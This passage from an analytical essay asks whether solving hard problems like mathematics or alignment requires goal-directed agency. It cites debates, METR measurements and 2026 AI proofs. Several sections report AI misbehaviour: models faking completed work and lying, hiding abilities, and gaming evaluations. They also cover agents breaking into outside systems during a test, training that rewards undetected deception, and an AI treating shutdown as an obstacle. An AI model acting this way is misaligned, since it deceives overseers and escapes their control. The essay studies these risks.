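Ngo wondered whether an AI could plan without aiming at anything in the real world. He imagined a planner that receives a description of a situation and a goal, and writes a plan for that situation whether or not the situation is real. Yudkowsky agreed that the idea was coherent and might be somewhat safer. But he doubted that training an AI on imaginary situations would reliably produce one that cared only about those. A user could also describe the real world to the planner and get a plan for it. A plan that would manipulate or kill its imaginary operators might do the same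 to real ones.

This shows that the planner could be a very dangerous tool, but not that it would act against its user. Someone would still have to give it a real situation and a goal, and then carry out the plan. That person could refuse a plan that looked harmful, but this protection weakens as plans become too complicated for people to check.

Ngo also questioned how hard a task has to be before such arguments apply. According to one common argument, most plans that would cure cancer involve gaining resources in ways that harm people, so an AI that can find a working plan will probably be dangerous. Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument is clearly wrong about chess, and he guessed that it was also wrong about proving the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. Because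 the argument is worded the same way for every task, it can't show whether curing cancer or solving alignment is more like beating a grandmaster or more like taking over the galaxy.

Another participant suggested that a task becomes dangerous when it is both difficult and closely connected with the real world. Ngo found this reasonable but asked why the line should fall at one level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level, and nobody gave him a way to calculate where it should fall.

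### Whether new understanding needs an agent

In an October 2022 essay, Benson-Tilsen gave a different reason for connecting problem solving with agency, arguing that new understanding tends to bring agency with it. He made his claims broad partly because he hoped any inconsistencies would show where better concepts were needed.

Benson-Tilsen pointed out that an idea is of little use on its own. A computer can simulate a coffee cup in great detail, but the simulation does not help anyone pick up a cup or talk about one until something connects it with those abilities. People also have to extend ideas. They first used numbers for counting, and later had to work out what a negative number could mean. He thought that interpreting and extending ideas requires an agent. Some methods even depend on a complete problem solver. For example, the advice to try an easier version of a problem is useless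 to anything that can't think of an easier version and solve it.

However, the agent could be the person using the AI. Benson-Tilsen accepted that a new idea can become part of an existing agent's thinking, but he expected new agency to be necessary when ideas arrive faster than existing agents can absorb them.

The Riemann proof suggests that people can sometimes benefit from reasoning they have not followed themselves. Reading it at one line per second, without sleep, would take 197 days, but mathematicians can already use the theorem because computers have checked the proof. A method for aligning AI might be different, since people would probably want to know why it worked before trusting it with a powerful system. Benson-Tilsen's argument is therefore more convincing for alignment than for formal mathematics.

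He also argued that understanding gained for one purpose is useful for others. Some of the scientists who first studied radioactivity were curious about the world or hoped for plentiful energy, and their discoveries later made nuclear weapons possible. This example is a good reason to expect a solver's knowledge to be useful outside its original problem, but the discoveries did not give anyone the goal of building a bomb. New knowledge gives an agent more power to pursue its goals, which is different from creating an agent.

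#### What a search for understanding might find

In his other argument, people who don't know how to solve a problem have a computer search for a program that can. If the problem is hard enough, that program would have to find a lot of new understanding, so it would probably keep finding more, like the strong minds in his later essay. Benson-Tilsen expected a program that could do this almost without limit to be a mind, and he thought minds have agency.

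Prime numbers show why such a search might find something that can go beyond its original task. A program could print the first million primes from a stored list, but the list would contain about seven million digits. A program that calculates primes needs only a few lines, so a search that favours short programs will find it first. With a small change, that program will continue past the millionth prime. Similarly, a compact method for making discoveries may be easier to find than a huge collection of discoveries.

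However, the prime program will only ever find primes. A system could similarly keep making discoveries in one branch of mathematics without learning to pursue anything outside it. Real training also doesn't simply select the shortest program, and large networks can memorise a great deal. The argument gives some reason to expect a solver to keep finding new ideas, but it mostly assumes the step from finding ideas to having goals in the world.

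### Soares on long tasks and wanting

By 2023, some people thought language models had made worries about AI goals look outdated, because these models knew a lot but didn't seem to want anything. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023), Soares replied that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects. He thought their apparent lack of wants and their weakness at long tasks were more or less the same fact.

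Soares used "wanting" to describe a pattern of behaviour, whatever the AI might feel. An AI wants an outcome in this sense if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He borrowed Yudkowsky's example of a blender. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry to load itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might start to talk about its goals.

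Long real-world projects keep going wrong in unexpected ways. An AI that switched targets after each setback would rarely finish them. Soares concluded that an AI that reliably finishes such projects must keep returning to the same target. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI* (2024) makes a similar argument about original science. People can't prepare an AI for every surprise in its research, so it will have to handle surprises itself, and the abilities this requires make goal-directed behaviour likely.

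One might try to avoid the problem by asking the AI for a complete plan and then switching it off. Soares had argued elsewhere that such a plan would be impossibly large, even for chess. If an opponent has about 30 legal moves each turn, a plan that covers every reply for ten turns needs 30¹⁰, or roughly 600 trillion, branches. In science, a surprising result may also change how researchers think about a research problem, so they could not describe the later steps in advance, and something would have to work those steps out as the results come in.

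#### Who chooses the goal

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was not persuaded that solving hard problems requires an AI to pursue goals. A user can ask an AI which action would best achieve X, carry it out, and ask again when something goes wrong. The next day, the user can ask about Y. If the AI gives good advice both times, it is skilled at finding actions, but the user chooses the goal.

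By Soares's definition, the user and the AI together "want" X. Christiano objected that arguments about AI danger need a stronger kind of wanting, one that the user can't change by asking for something else. He thought Soares had shown the weaker kind and then drawn conclusions about the stronger kind. This objection is largely right, because an AI that returns to its assigned target after each setback would not necessarily resist a new assignment.

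Another critic suggested training an AI for a six-month project without rewarding it for the final result. A person would review each hour of its work and judge whether it seemed likely to help. At 40 hours a week, that would be about a thousand reviews. The AI would learn to do work that looks promising to the reviewer, so it would have less reason to pursue outcomes six months away. But it might miss good strategies that the reviewer did not recognise, and it might learn to impress the reviewer.

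Design work may require even less pursuit of goals. If developers train an AI to design fusion reactors by scoring each design in a simulation, they reward it for good designs but not for persuading anyone to build one.

Soares added that an AI could learn to pursue a target very persistently, but not the target its developers intended. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans ended up wanting things like good food and the admiration of friends, and later invented contraception. An AI with an unintended target would treat its developers' attempt to shut it down as another obstacle to get around.

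A reviewer of Soares's essay later agreed that an AI can't pursue long projects by itself without trying hard to accomplish long-term goals. But the reviewer listed several ways to avoid disaster. An AI could want to be honest and helpful even more than it wants to finish its project. Developers could design its desire to finish so that betraying people never seemed worthwhile. Or they could keep people involved in decisions instead of building fully autonomous systems.

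### What training on long tasks rewards

Companies increasingly train AI to do long tasks by itself. Apollo Research's *We Need a Science of Scheming* (2026) explains why this could teach an AI to seek resources. Apollo defines scheming as secretly pursuing goals the developers did not intend.

Suppose an agent can spend ten minutes getting a second computer, doubling its speed. On a task that would otherwise take 20 minutes, this saves no time, because the agent spends ten minutes getting the computer and ten finishing the work. On a task that would otherwise take 30 days, getting the computer saves about 15 days. If training rewards agents for finishing sooner, it will reward getting the computer on the long task but not on the short one.

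Apollo Research gives a similar example from AI research, where agents with more computing power are more likely to produce results that earn a reward. Deceiving the people or agents who allocate that power could also help. Developers can penalise such behaviour when they detect it, but they will miss some cases, which will still earn the reward. Training could therefore favour misbehaviour that is harder to detect.

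This argument goes further than Soares's because it identifies something that training would reinforce. It still depends on what the training allows the agent to do. If an agent has no way to get more computing power or influence the people who judge it, training can't reward it for doing so. An agent may also learn that asking for a second computer helps with one kind of task without starting to seek power in general.

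Apollo Research reports that existing models sometimes hide abilities they might lose, or break a rule and lie about it when they believe a goal requires it. It says researchers disagree about how likely advanced AI is to scheme. To improve on their estimates, it wants to measure whether models become more likely to game their evaluations as they get larger or train in a wider variety of settings.

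### Understanding more and acting less

Ngo's hope for an AI that understands the world better than people do, but does much less to change it, rested partly on his view that people pursue goals because of emotions and rewards that evolved over a very long time. He thought that without these, people would be much safer but not much worse at recognising patterns.

Ngo compared a system that solves problems without pursuing goals to the visual cortex, the part of the brain that interprets what the eyes see, which does something very impressive without trying to catch or eat anything. Yudkowsky replied that no animal consists only of a visual cortex. Animals need something that acts, but a solver might not, because a person can read its answer and act on it. The harder question is whether a problem like alignment can be solved mainly by recognising patterns or requires planning and revising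 a long investigation. Ngo said that running a company requires motivation, long-term memory and coherence over long periods, and a large research project may require much the same.

He also accepted that evolution is not the only reason people seek power. Money and influence are useful for almost any ambitious goal, so an AI without human emotions might seek them for practical reasons. But this requires the AI to have an ambitious goal, and it could understand why power is useful without wanting any.

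People often have skills they are not inclined to use. A locksmith can open a neighbour's door but normally doesn't. A language model can likewise write convincing dialogue for a thief and then explain how to prevent theft. So an AI's knowledge of how to do harm is poor evidence that it will. But as with Yudkowsky's blue cars, a small change in the model's instructions or training could lead it to use the skill.

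#### Goals limited to one task

A solver might also have a real goal limited to its current task. It could work hard on a proof, overcome many obstacles and stop as soon as the proof was complete. Designs such as Scientist AI go further and try to avoid giving the system any goals.

An AI's goals may not stay limited, partly because goals don't automatically come with a time limit. If an AI learns to want a problem solved, it may also want to protect the solution after its session ends. Actions that help only after the session earn no extra reward during it, so training doesn't necessarily encourage this broader goal. But training might not discourage it either, since an AI with the broader goal might behave the same way while working on the problem.

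An AI with a limited goal can also pursue it by harmful means. If it cares only about finishing a proof by Friday, it has no reason to take over anything after that, but it might have a reason to take over someone else's computers before then. Developers would have to limit what the AI may do as well as what it is trying to achieve.

### What the world-model theorem proves

Ngo's hope requires understanding to be possible without much agency. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals must have learned how its environment works. The proof doesn't show that a system that understands its environment must be such an agent, so it doesn't rule out Ngo's hope.

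The analysis uses a simplified environment with a finite number of states. The agent can always see the current state, and it can eventually get from any state to any other. An action may have several possible results, but their probabilities never change. The agent receives a goal, which may consist of many steps or give it a choice between different sequences of steps. For every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

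The proof works by giving the agent carefully chosen goals and watching what it does. Suppose a worn button opens a door 70% of the time. A robot must press the button 100 times, and it can choose between the goal of the door opening at most k times and the goal of it opening more than k times. The robot first steps left or right to show which goal it has chosen.

A competent robot will choose "more than 50" if k is 50 and "at most 90" if k is 90, because the door will probably open about 70 times. An observer can try different values of k to find where the robot changes its choice, which will be near 70, and so learn how reliable the button is from the robot's choices alone. Repeating this for every action in every state gives a complete model of the environment.

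Richens and colleagues showed that the estimate of a probability P is wrong by no more than

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For the button, P is 0.7. If the robot's failure rate is 0.1, the estimate could be wrong by 22 percentage points when n is 11, 7 points when n is 101, and 2 points when n is 1,001. An agent that can handle longer goals must therefore have a more accurate model, even if it fails fairly often.

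In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) extended the result to agents that choose some actions at random and to environments they can only partly observe. He also showed that the result holds for agents that are competent at fewer kinds of goal. For agents that act partly at random, his proof requires a failure rate below one half.

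#### Why the theorem does not run the other way

The theorem shows that broad skill at achieving goals requires understanding, but not that understanding leads an AI to pursue goals. A program could predict the weather very accurately without preferring one kind of weather to another. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that is good only at producing immediate results does not need a model of this kind. Such an agent may know which of two buttons is more reliable, but an observer could not tell from its choices whether the buttons work 70% and 20% of the time or 7% and 2%.

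The proof shows that an agent "contains" a world model only in the sense that an observer could work out the model from the agent's choices. It does not show that the agent consults a model when it makes them. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is ambiguous, and that even a rule for choosing actions can be seen as containing one.

The theorem is a problem for anyone who hopes to build a very capable agent and keep it ignorant. An agent that could achieve many long goals in a busy office would have to learn a good deal about how the people there respond to it. But the theorem implies knowledge only of the environment in which the agent is competent. A theorem prover that could achieve any goal within a formal proof would need an excellent model of proofs but not of people.

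However, an older result shows that a planning program can work out what to do if it has a good world model and a goal. So an AI that only understands the world may be easy to turn into an agent, even though understanding did not make it one. A developer or user would have to decide to do this, unless training had already given the AI a goal.

### How long AI can keep working towards a goal

METR's measurements come closest to testing Ngo's idea that an AI scientist could work well for days but lose track after a week or more. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and later updates.

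| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

From 2019 onward, the horizon doubled about every 196 days. From 2024 onward, it doubled every 89 days, according to the January figures. METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the results for recent models by up to 20%. In May, the UK AI Security Institute calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time.

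Sixteen hours is two working days, so these models were still within the range in which Ngo expected his AI scientist to do well. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would reach a 40-hour working week in a little over five months and a 160-hour working month in just over thirteen. Nobody can yet confirm this from METR's series, because METR considers its tasks too short for reliable estimates above 16 hours.

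The rapid rise is consistent with Ngo's view of how AI learns. He thought that an AI would lack long-term coherence if developers never trained it to have it, and companies have worked hard to train for it. But the rise does show that his safety measure would require companies to give up an ability they are eager to sell.

A time horizon is also weaker evidence of persistence than it may seem. It measures how long a person would need for a task, and an AI may finish the same task much faster. The tasks come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, while a scientist often has to decide what to work on and judge whether the work has succeeded. A 50% success rate is also low for a long project. An AI that could not notice and repair its failures would complete a project of five such tasks in a row only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

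#### Measuring persistence and motives

*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* proposes that the abilities behind long tasks include persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and describes simple tests to measure each more directly. Scores on one adaptability test had a correlation of 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software. Three other tests had correlations above 0.8.

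These results are preliminary. Newer models tend to be better at almost everything, so a high correlation does not show that adaptability causes success at long tasks. Another limitation is that the tests measure whether a model can keep going when asked, so a model could score very well and still have no goal until the next user gives it one.

Even then, models sometimes stop early. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told the 80,000 Hours podcast that when people gave models a hundred items to work through, the models would try a few and then pretend to have solved the rest. He said Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, both from early 2025, lied quite blatantly.

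This looks like a lack of persistence, and it supports the view that those models were not very agentic over long periods. But a model that has learned to get approval from whoever checks its work might do the same thing, because pretending to solve a hundred problems is quicker than solving them. It would then be pursuing a goal effectively, though not the one its user intended. Researchers could test these explanations by varying how carefully they check the work. A model that loses track of the task should fail about as often either way, while one that has learned to get approval should cheat less when it predicts that it will be caught.

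After AI agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation in July 2026, METR reported that they seemed motivated mainly by finding out how the evaluation was scored. If so, they did not need any goal beyond the evaluation to do serious harm outside it.

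## What kinds of AI have solved hard open problems so far

In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Ngo was optimistic partly because narrow systems had mastered chess, Go and protein folding. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second and scoring them with human-written rules. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from games how to evaluate positions. AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 laboratory-measured protein structures. Each of these tasks had a fixed form and a quick way to score an attempt, so a system could become extremely good at one without information about anything else.

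An open problem in mathematics is a harder test because the solution may come from any branch of the subject and may need an idea nobody has had. Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at such work while still far from general, and Yudkowsky thought a shallow prover with an enormous search might solve some of these problems. Results from 2025 and 2026 show which kind of AI first solved such problems.

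### Known answers and open problems

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The people who wrote the problems know the answers, and a program can check them. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest level, in July 2025, the best AI solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, but those errors can't account for most of the rise.

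Epoch also has a set of 68 problems from Paul Erdős that were still open. Astra had solved nearly all the research-level problems with known answers, but it solved only two of these within a fixed budget. A bigger budget would probably have helped, but the result is a useful corrective to company announcements, which mostly list successes.

A company can also pick problems after seeing which ones its model can solve. In July 2026, OpenAI had an early version of Astra work on long-standing open problems and published ten of the results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. They included work on high-dimensional geometry, error-correcting codes and lattice cryptography, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). OpenAI said that finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000, according to a statement quoted in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major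 Open Mathematics Problems*. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated the arguments into Lean. Willison (2026), who took the $2,000 to be the cost of each solution, pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it spent money on without solving.

### A new approach to primitive sets

A smaller problem shows most clearly what an AI contributed. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no member divides another, so {4, 6, 9} is primitive and {3, 6} is not. In 1966 Erdős and two colleagues made a conjecture about how large, in a particular sense, such a set can be when all its members are large. Jared Lichtman, who had proved a related conjecture for his doctorate, worked on this one for years.

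In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, a general-purpose chatbot model, found a proof for an open problem without human guidance. Since 1935, mathematicians had begun by translating such problems into probability. The model skipped that step and used an old tool, the von Mangoldt function Λ(q), which equals log p if q is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise. The sum of Λ over all the divisors of n is always log n. For example, the divisors of 12 with nonzero Λ are 2, 4 and 3, and log 2 + log 2 + log 3 = log 12.

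Lichtman, Terence Tao and several others then developed the idea into a paper. Because the terms add up to log n, dividing each by log n gives the probabilities for a random walk that starts at n and repeatedly divides by a prime power. From 12, the walk goes to 6 with probability 28%, to 3 with 28% and to 4 with 44%. Every number it reaches divides the ones before it, so the walk can land on at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of landing on each member therefore add up to at most 1, which limits how large the set can be.

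Humans contributed the downward walk, among other things, and wrote and checked the final proofs. These settle several other conjectures and include a short new proof of the conjecture Lichtman had spent four years on. Tao thought the AI's work had revealed a link between two areas of mathematics that nobody had made explicit. The AI was probably not just repeating a memorised pattern, since experts had been avoiding the approach that worked.

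By the end of May, an unreleased OpenAI model had disproved another of Erdős's conjectures, about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane. Erdős thought the largest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, but the model showed that it can grow faster than he believed. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who was impressed, had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture himself.

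### Ten thousand agents and a fluid

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the Millennium Prize Problems, one of which asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly must stay smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had found a case in which the speed does become infinite.

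OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inward, stretching long and thin and spinning faster as it shrinks. An outside force acts on the fluid. As the speed grows, the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms in the equations grow too, but they cancel so precisely that the force stays smooth and the total energy finite.

The system was a group of about 10,000 agents, all running an internal model more capable than Astra. OpenAI does not describe the model as specialised in mathematics. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message one another. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agent started. If all 10,000 had worked the whole time, they would have worked about 880,000 hours in total, which would take a single agent about a century. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by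 credit controversy* (2026) gives the cost as "millions of dollars".

People made most of the strategic decisions. OpenAI's staff chose the problems and told some groups of agents to look for a proof and others for a disproof. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach. They moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the new solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect each group's best ideas and pass them on to other groups. No agent had to decide what was worth months of effort, which is a large part of running a research project.

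#### How the proof has held up

Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that this check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, the Clay institute said three days after the announcement that the problem had "apparently been settled", though its formal review will take years.

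In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a correct solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem therefore seems to be true, but a mathematician who studies the written proof may not learn why the verified one works.

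It is less certain how independent the discovery was. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been using AI on closely related equations and kept drafts in Codex. OpenAI started its project after hearing a rumour about their progress, and Scientific American reports that its full solution followed a method similar to theirs. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It first said that anonymised data from their use of its products could have helped train its models, though this was unlikely. It later said an investigation had ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's prompts. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that Lean can't settle this kind of dispute, because it checks only the argument, not its origin.

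The official problem allows an outside force, but many mathematicians also wanted to know what happens without one. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed to have settled that case too. A key step depends on a file of numerical data that they had not yet released, so nobody could fully check the claim.

### From October to the Riemann proof

On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Many came with Lean proofs, and the company warned that the rest might contain errors. On October 26 it announced three more results. These included a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how long a wave can stay tightly focused, and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow any algorithm must be at certain logic puzzles. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката*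 (2026) reports that the models produced the smoothing proof on October 18 and the disproof on October 16, and that each was formalized in Lean a day later. Three outside experts agreed to lead a review of the disproof.

The third result was the Yang–Mills existence proof. The committee of physicists that accepted it checked that the Lean code, about a million lines long, stated the right problem, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written version. Mint reports that the proof builds on methods Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten believes ten people like Balaban could have finished it by the 1990s, so the proof may be better evidence of an AI's stamina than of its originality. He sees no similar starting point for the mass gap.

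The Riemann hypothesis is a better test of originality. According to Understanding AI, Tao said in March that people prize the problem because solving it should take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Howlett reports in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that in August Claude still could not prove the hypothesis but made progress on a related problem. The hypothesis was proved three months later.

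Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge steered the research towards a promising approach, and Claude supplied more and more of the mathematics. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) mentions that Claude suggested how long to make a chain of constructions called theta lifts. Alpöge admitted that he had not mastered some of the mathematics in his own proof. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes the Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz comparing the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

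Outsiders can't say exactly how powerful the model was. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that Alpöge's announcement did not name the version of Claude. It was also unclear from early reports how much computing power the model used.

Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician in Rome who has worked on the problem for almost 12 years without AI, may produce a second proof. He released an incomplete draft on the same day. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considers the draft credible and without major gaps. If the proof turns out to be correct, a human could prove the hypothesis without AI, so an AI did not need to be far more intelligent than humans to prove it.

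#### What this does to the 2021 predictions

Ngo was right that AI would become extraordinarily good at proving theorems while people were still in charge of the world. But the older pattern he relied on did not continue. The systems behind the largest results were general-purpose language models, or agents built from them, that could also write software and answer legal questions.

He could reply that these models are still much less general than people expected an AI that solved the Riemann hypothesis to be. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the models can solve the hardest mathematics problems but struggle to plan a wedding. If so, his forecast was right on the main point and wrong only about how specialised the first solvers would be.

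Yudkowsky's position is harder to determine. In 2021 he was fairly relaxed about the idea of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ends. In November 2026 he called it the mathematical result that people had named in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". These views are compatible, since a warning sign is supposed to come before the danger. But if it could come either long before the danger or just before it, it doesn't show how much time is left.

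### Specialised provers

Researchers have also built AI specifically for mathematics. The table lists four well-known systems from 2024 and 2025, with the first three ordered from most specialised to most general.

| System | What it contains | A notable result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry (DeepMind, 2024) | A small language model trained only on computer-generated geometry, and a program that draws logical consequences | Solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems |
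| AlphaProof (DeepMind, 2024) | A network pretrained on code and mathematics, then trained by reinforcement learning to write Lean | Solved 3 of the 6 problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (DeepSeek, 2025) | A general language model with further training in Lean | Solved 49 of 658 problems from a university competition |
| AlphaEvolve (DeepMind, 2025) | General language models that propose programs, and software that scores them | Multiplied 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications instead of 49 |

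AlphaGeometry, which never learned ordinary language, is the best evidence that a system can do difficult mathematics with almost no generality. But olympiad geometry is a small field where a few kinds of steps are enough, and people already knew how to solve the problems.

AlphaProof is an intermediate case, because DeepMind used a general model to help build a narrow one. The network that writes proofs contains little knowledge outside code and mathematics. Training it required far more practice problems than existed in Lean, so DeepMind used a version of Gemini, its general language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary mathematical writing into Lean.

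AlphaEvolve was the only one of the four built to improve on what people already knew. DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open problems, and it beat the best known result on about a fifth of them. The system as a whole is narrow, because it can work only on problems for which someone has written a scoring program. But it relies on general language models, and anyone with access to those models could use them for something else.

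By late 2026, general models had also taken over much of the work of formal provers. Anthropic formalised the full proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean around the start of September. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observed that this drew little attention.

This comparison favours general models, but it isn't fair, because the specialised systems are older and nobody has announced a narrow prover with anything like the computing power used by the Navier–Stokes agents. The specialised systems may have failed to settle a Millennium problem because they are narrow, because they are smaller or because they are older.

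### Mathematics and hacking in the same model

The strongest evidence for coupling in the record is these models' other capabilities. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI named Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. That level roughly covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had announced the ten mathematical results about a month earlier. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found weaknesses in cryptographic methods after the company spent $100,000 on tokens, as Willison notes.

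Someone who wanted Astra only for its mathematics would therefore also have got a system capable of dangerous hacking, as Yudkowsky's argument about shared methods predicts. Proving a theorem and breaking into a computer both require finding consequences that others have missed in a complicated set of rules. The overlap is even closer in cryptography, because a code's security can depend directly on an unsolved mathematical problem.

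But as with test scores that rise together, the reason may just be that OpenAI trained for both. The company wants to sell a model that writes software, and a model that understands software well can find flaws in it. Hacking is also easy to score, since an attack either gets into the system or does not.

We can't tell from Astra alone which explanation is right. A better test would be to train two copies of a model on mathematics, remove as much computer security material as possible from one copy's training data, and compare how well the two prove theorems and hack. If that copy did just as well at mathematics and much worse at hacking, Astra's combination of the two skills would have been OpenAI's choice.

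Companies have good commercial reasons to build general models. They can spread the cost of a general model over programmers, lawyers and millions of other customers, while a model that only proves theorems would have few buyers. So general models solved these problems first partly because companies invested more in them.

Some breadth probably helped. The Navier–Stokes agents could consult stored web pages, and the Yang–Mills proof depended on a research programme from the 1980s. A prover that works only in Lean can't use a paper until someone has translated it into Lean. In the work on primitive sets, the most valuable discovery was a connection between two fields. These examples favour a solver with good reading ability and broad mathematical knowledge, but none of them requires knowledge of office politics or how to break into a bank.

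### Why checkable problems came first

If 10,000 AI agents each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of proving a theorem, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Lean can then identify any correct proof for very little money.

Now suppose that people have to judge the attempts and mistakenly accept 1% of the faulty ones. They will accept about 100 wrong proofs and, at best, one or two right ones. The extra attempts mostly produce more convincing mistakes, so a large search can be almost worthless without a reliable check to turn a small chance of success into a large one.

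The same advantage applies during training, because a checker that rejects every faulty proof never rewards the persuasive mistakes that human judges might. Verification also lets an agent use another agent's lemma without reading the proof, and it keeps errors from accumulating as an argument grows.

In February, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems that require complete arguments in specialised fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that correctness is hard to establish for these problems without expert review. By September, Scientific American reports, Buckmaster and Alpöge could confirm an AI-assisted proof in Lean even though Buckmaster found the written explanation barely readable.

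But Lean may not explain the discoveries. The Navier–Stokes agents reached their solution first, and the formal proof took another 17 hours. The two October proofs also went into Lean a day after the models produced them. The agents may have checked smaller pieces along the way, and OpenAI has not said how it trained the model. Still, something in the system could tell promising ideas from hopeless ones before there was a complete formal proof to test. If the models did this themselves, the same ability might be useful on problems that have no checker.

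Even with a formal check, people have to vet the statement being proved and protect the checker from malicious code. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities verified the Riemann proof using an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Nobody suggested that Claude had tried to interfere with the check, but the precaution was sensible because no person had read the code in full.

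### Problems without a cheap check

The alignment problem has no official statement like the one for the Navier–Stokes problem. The Clay institute had specified exactly which four results would count, including two in which a force acts on the fluid, so OpenAI could tell that its result qualified even though it left the more natural question open. Nobody can yet define what it means for an AI to do what people want precisely enough for a computer to check. If an AI solved a slightly wrong version of the problem, its proof could be valid and the resulting system still unsafe.

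Some parts of alignment research are easier to check than others. A researcher can ask an AI for inputs that make another model misbehave, then run that model to see whether they work. She can also ask for a proof that a small network never gives a certain output. Recent progress in mathematics is encouraging for tasks like these. It is less helpful for judging whether a model that behaves well in every test will still behave well once it is powerful enough that people can't stop it, because the only direct check may come too late.

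People can also check an argument by reading and understanding it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through the AI proof of a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis, which they have not done for other recent AI proofs. So people can sometimes understand an AI's mathematics, but doing so may take a long time. Alpöge's work with Claude produced more than 250,000 pages. At 20 pages a day, one mathematician would need 34 years to read them, and a hundred mathematicians sharing the work would need about four months. People would also have to read and understand an equally long argument that a new AI is safe, because no computer could certify it.

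Whether AI's success in mathematics is a hopeful sign for alignment depends on why the models succeeded. If they succeeded mainly because proofs are easy to check, that success need not have made them dangerous in other ways, but it is also unlikely to carry over to alignment. If they have developed good judgement about ideas that nobody has checked, they may soon be able to help with alignment, but they may also use that judgement for planning, persuasion and building better AI. There would be more reason for hope if judgement about research carried over to alignment much sooner than to gaining power. We can't yet learn from the mathematical results whether it will, because all of them came from problems whose answers someone could eventually check.

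## Attempts to build a strong problem solver that stays narrow

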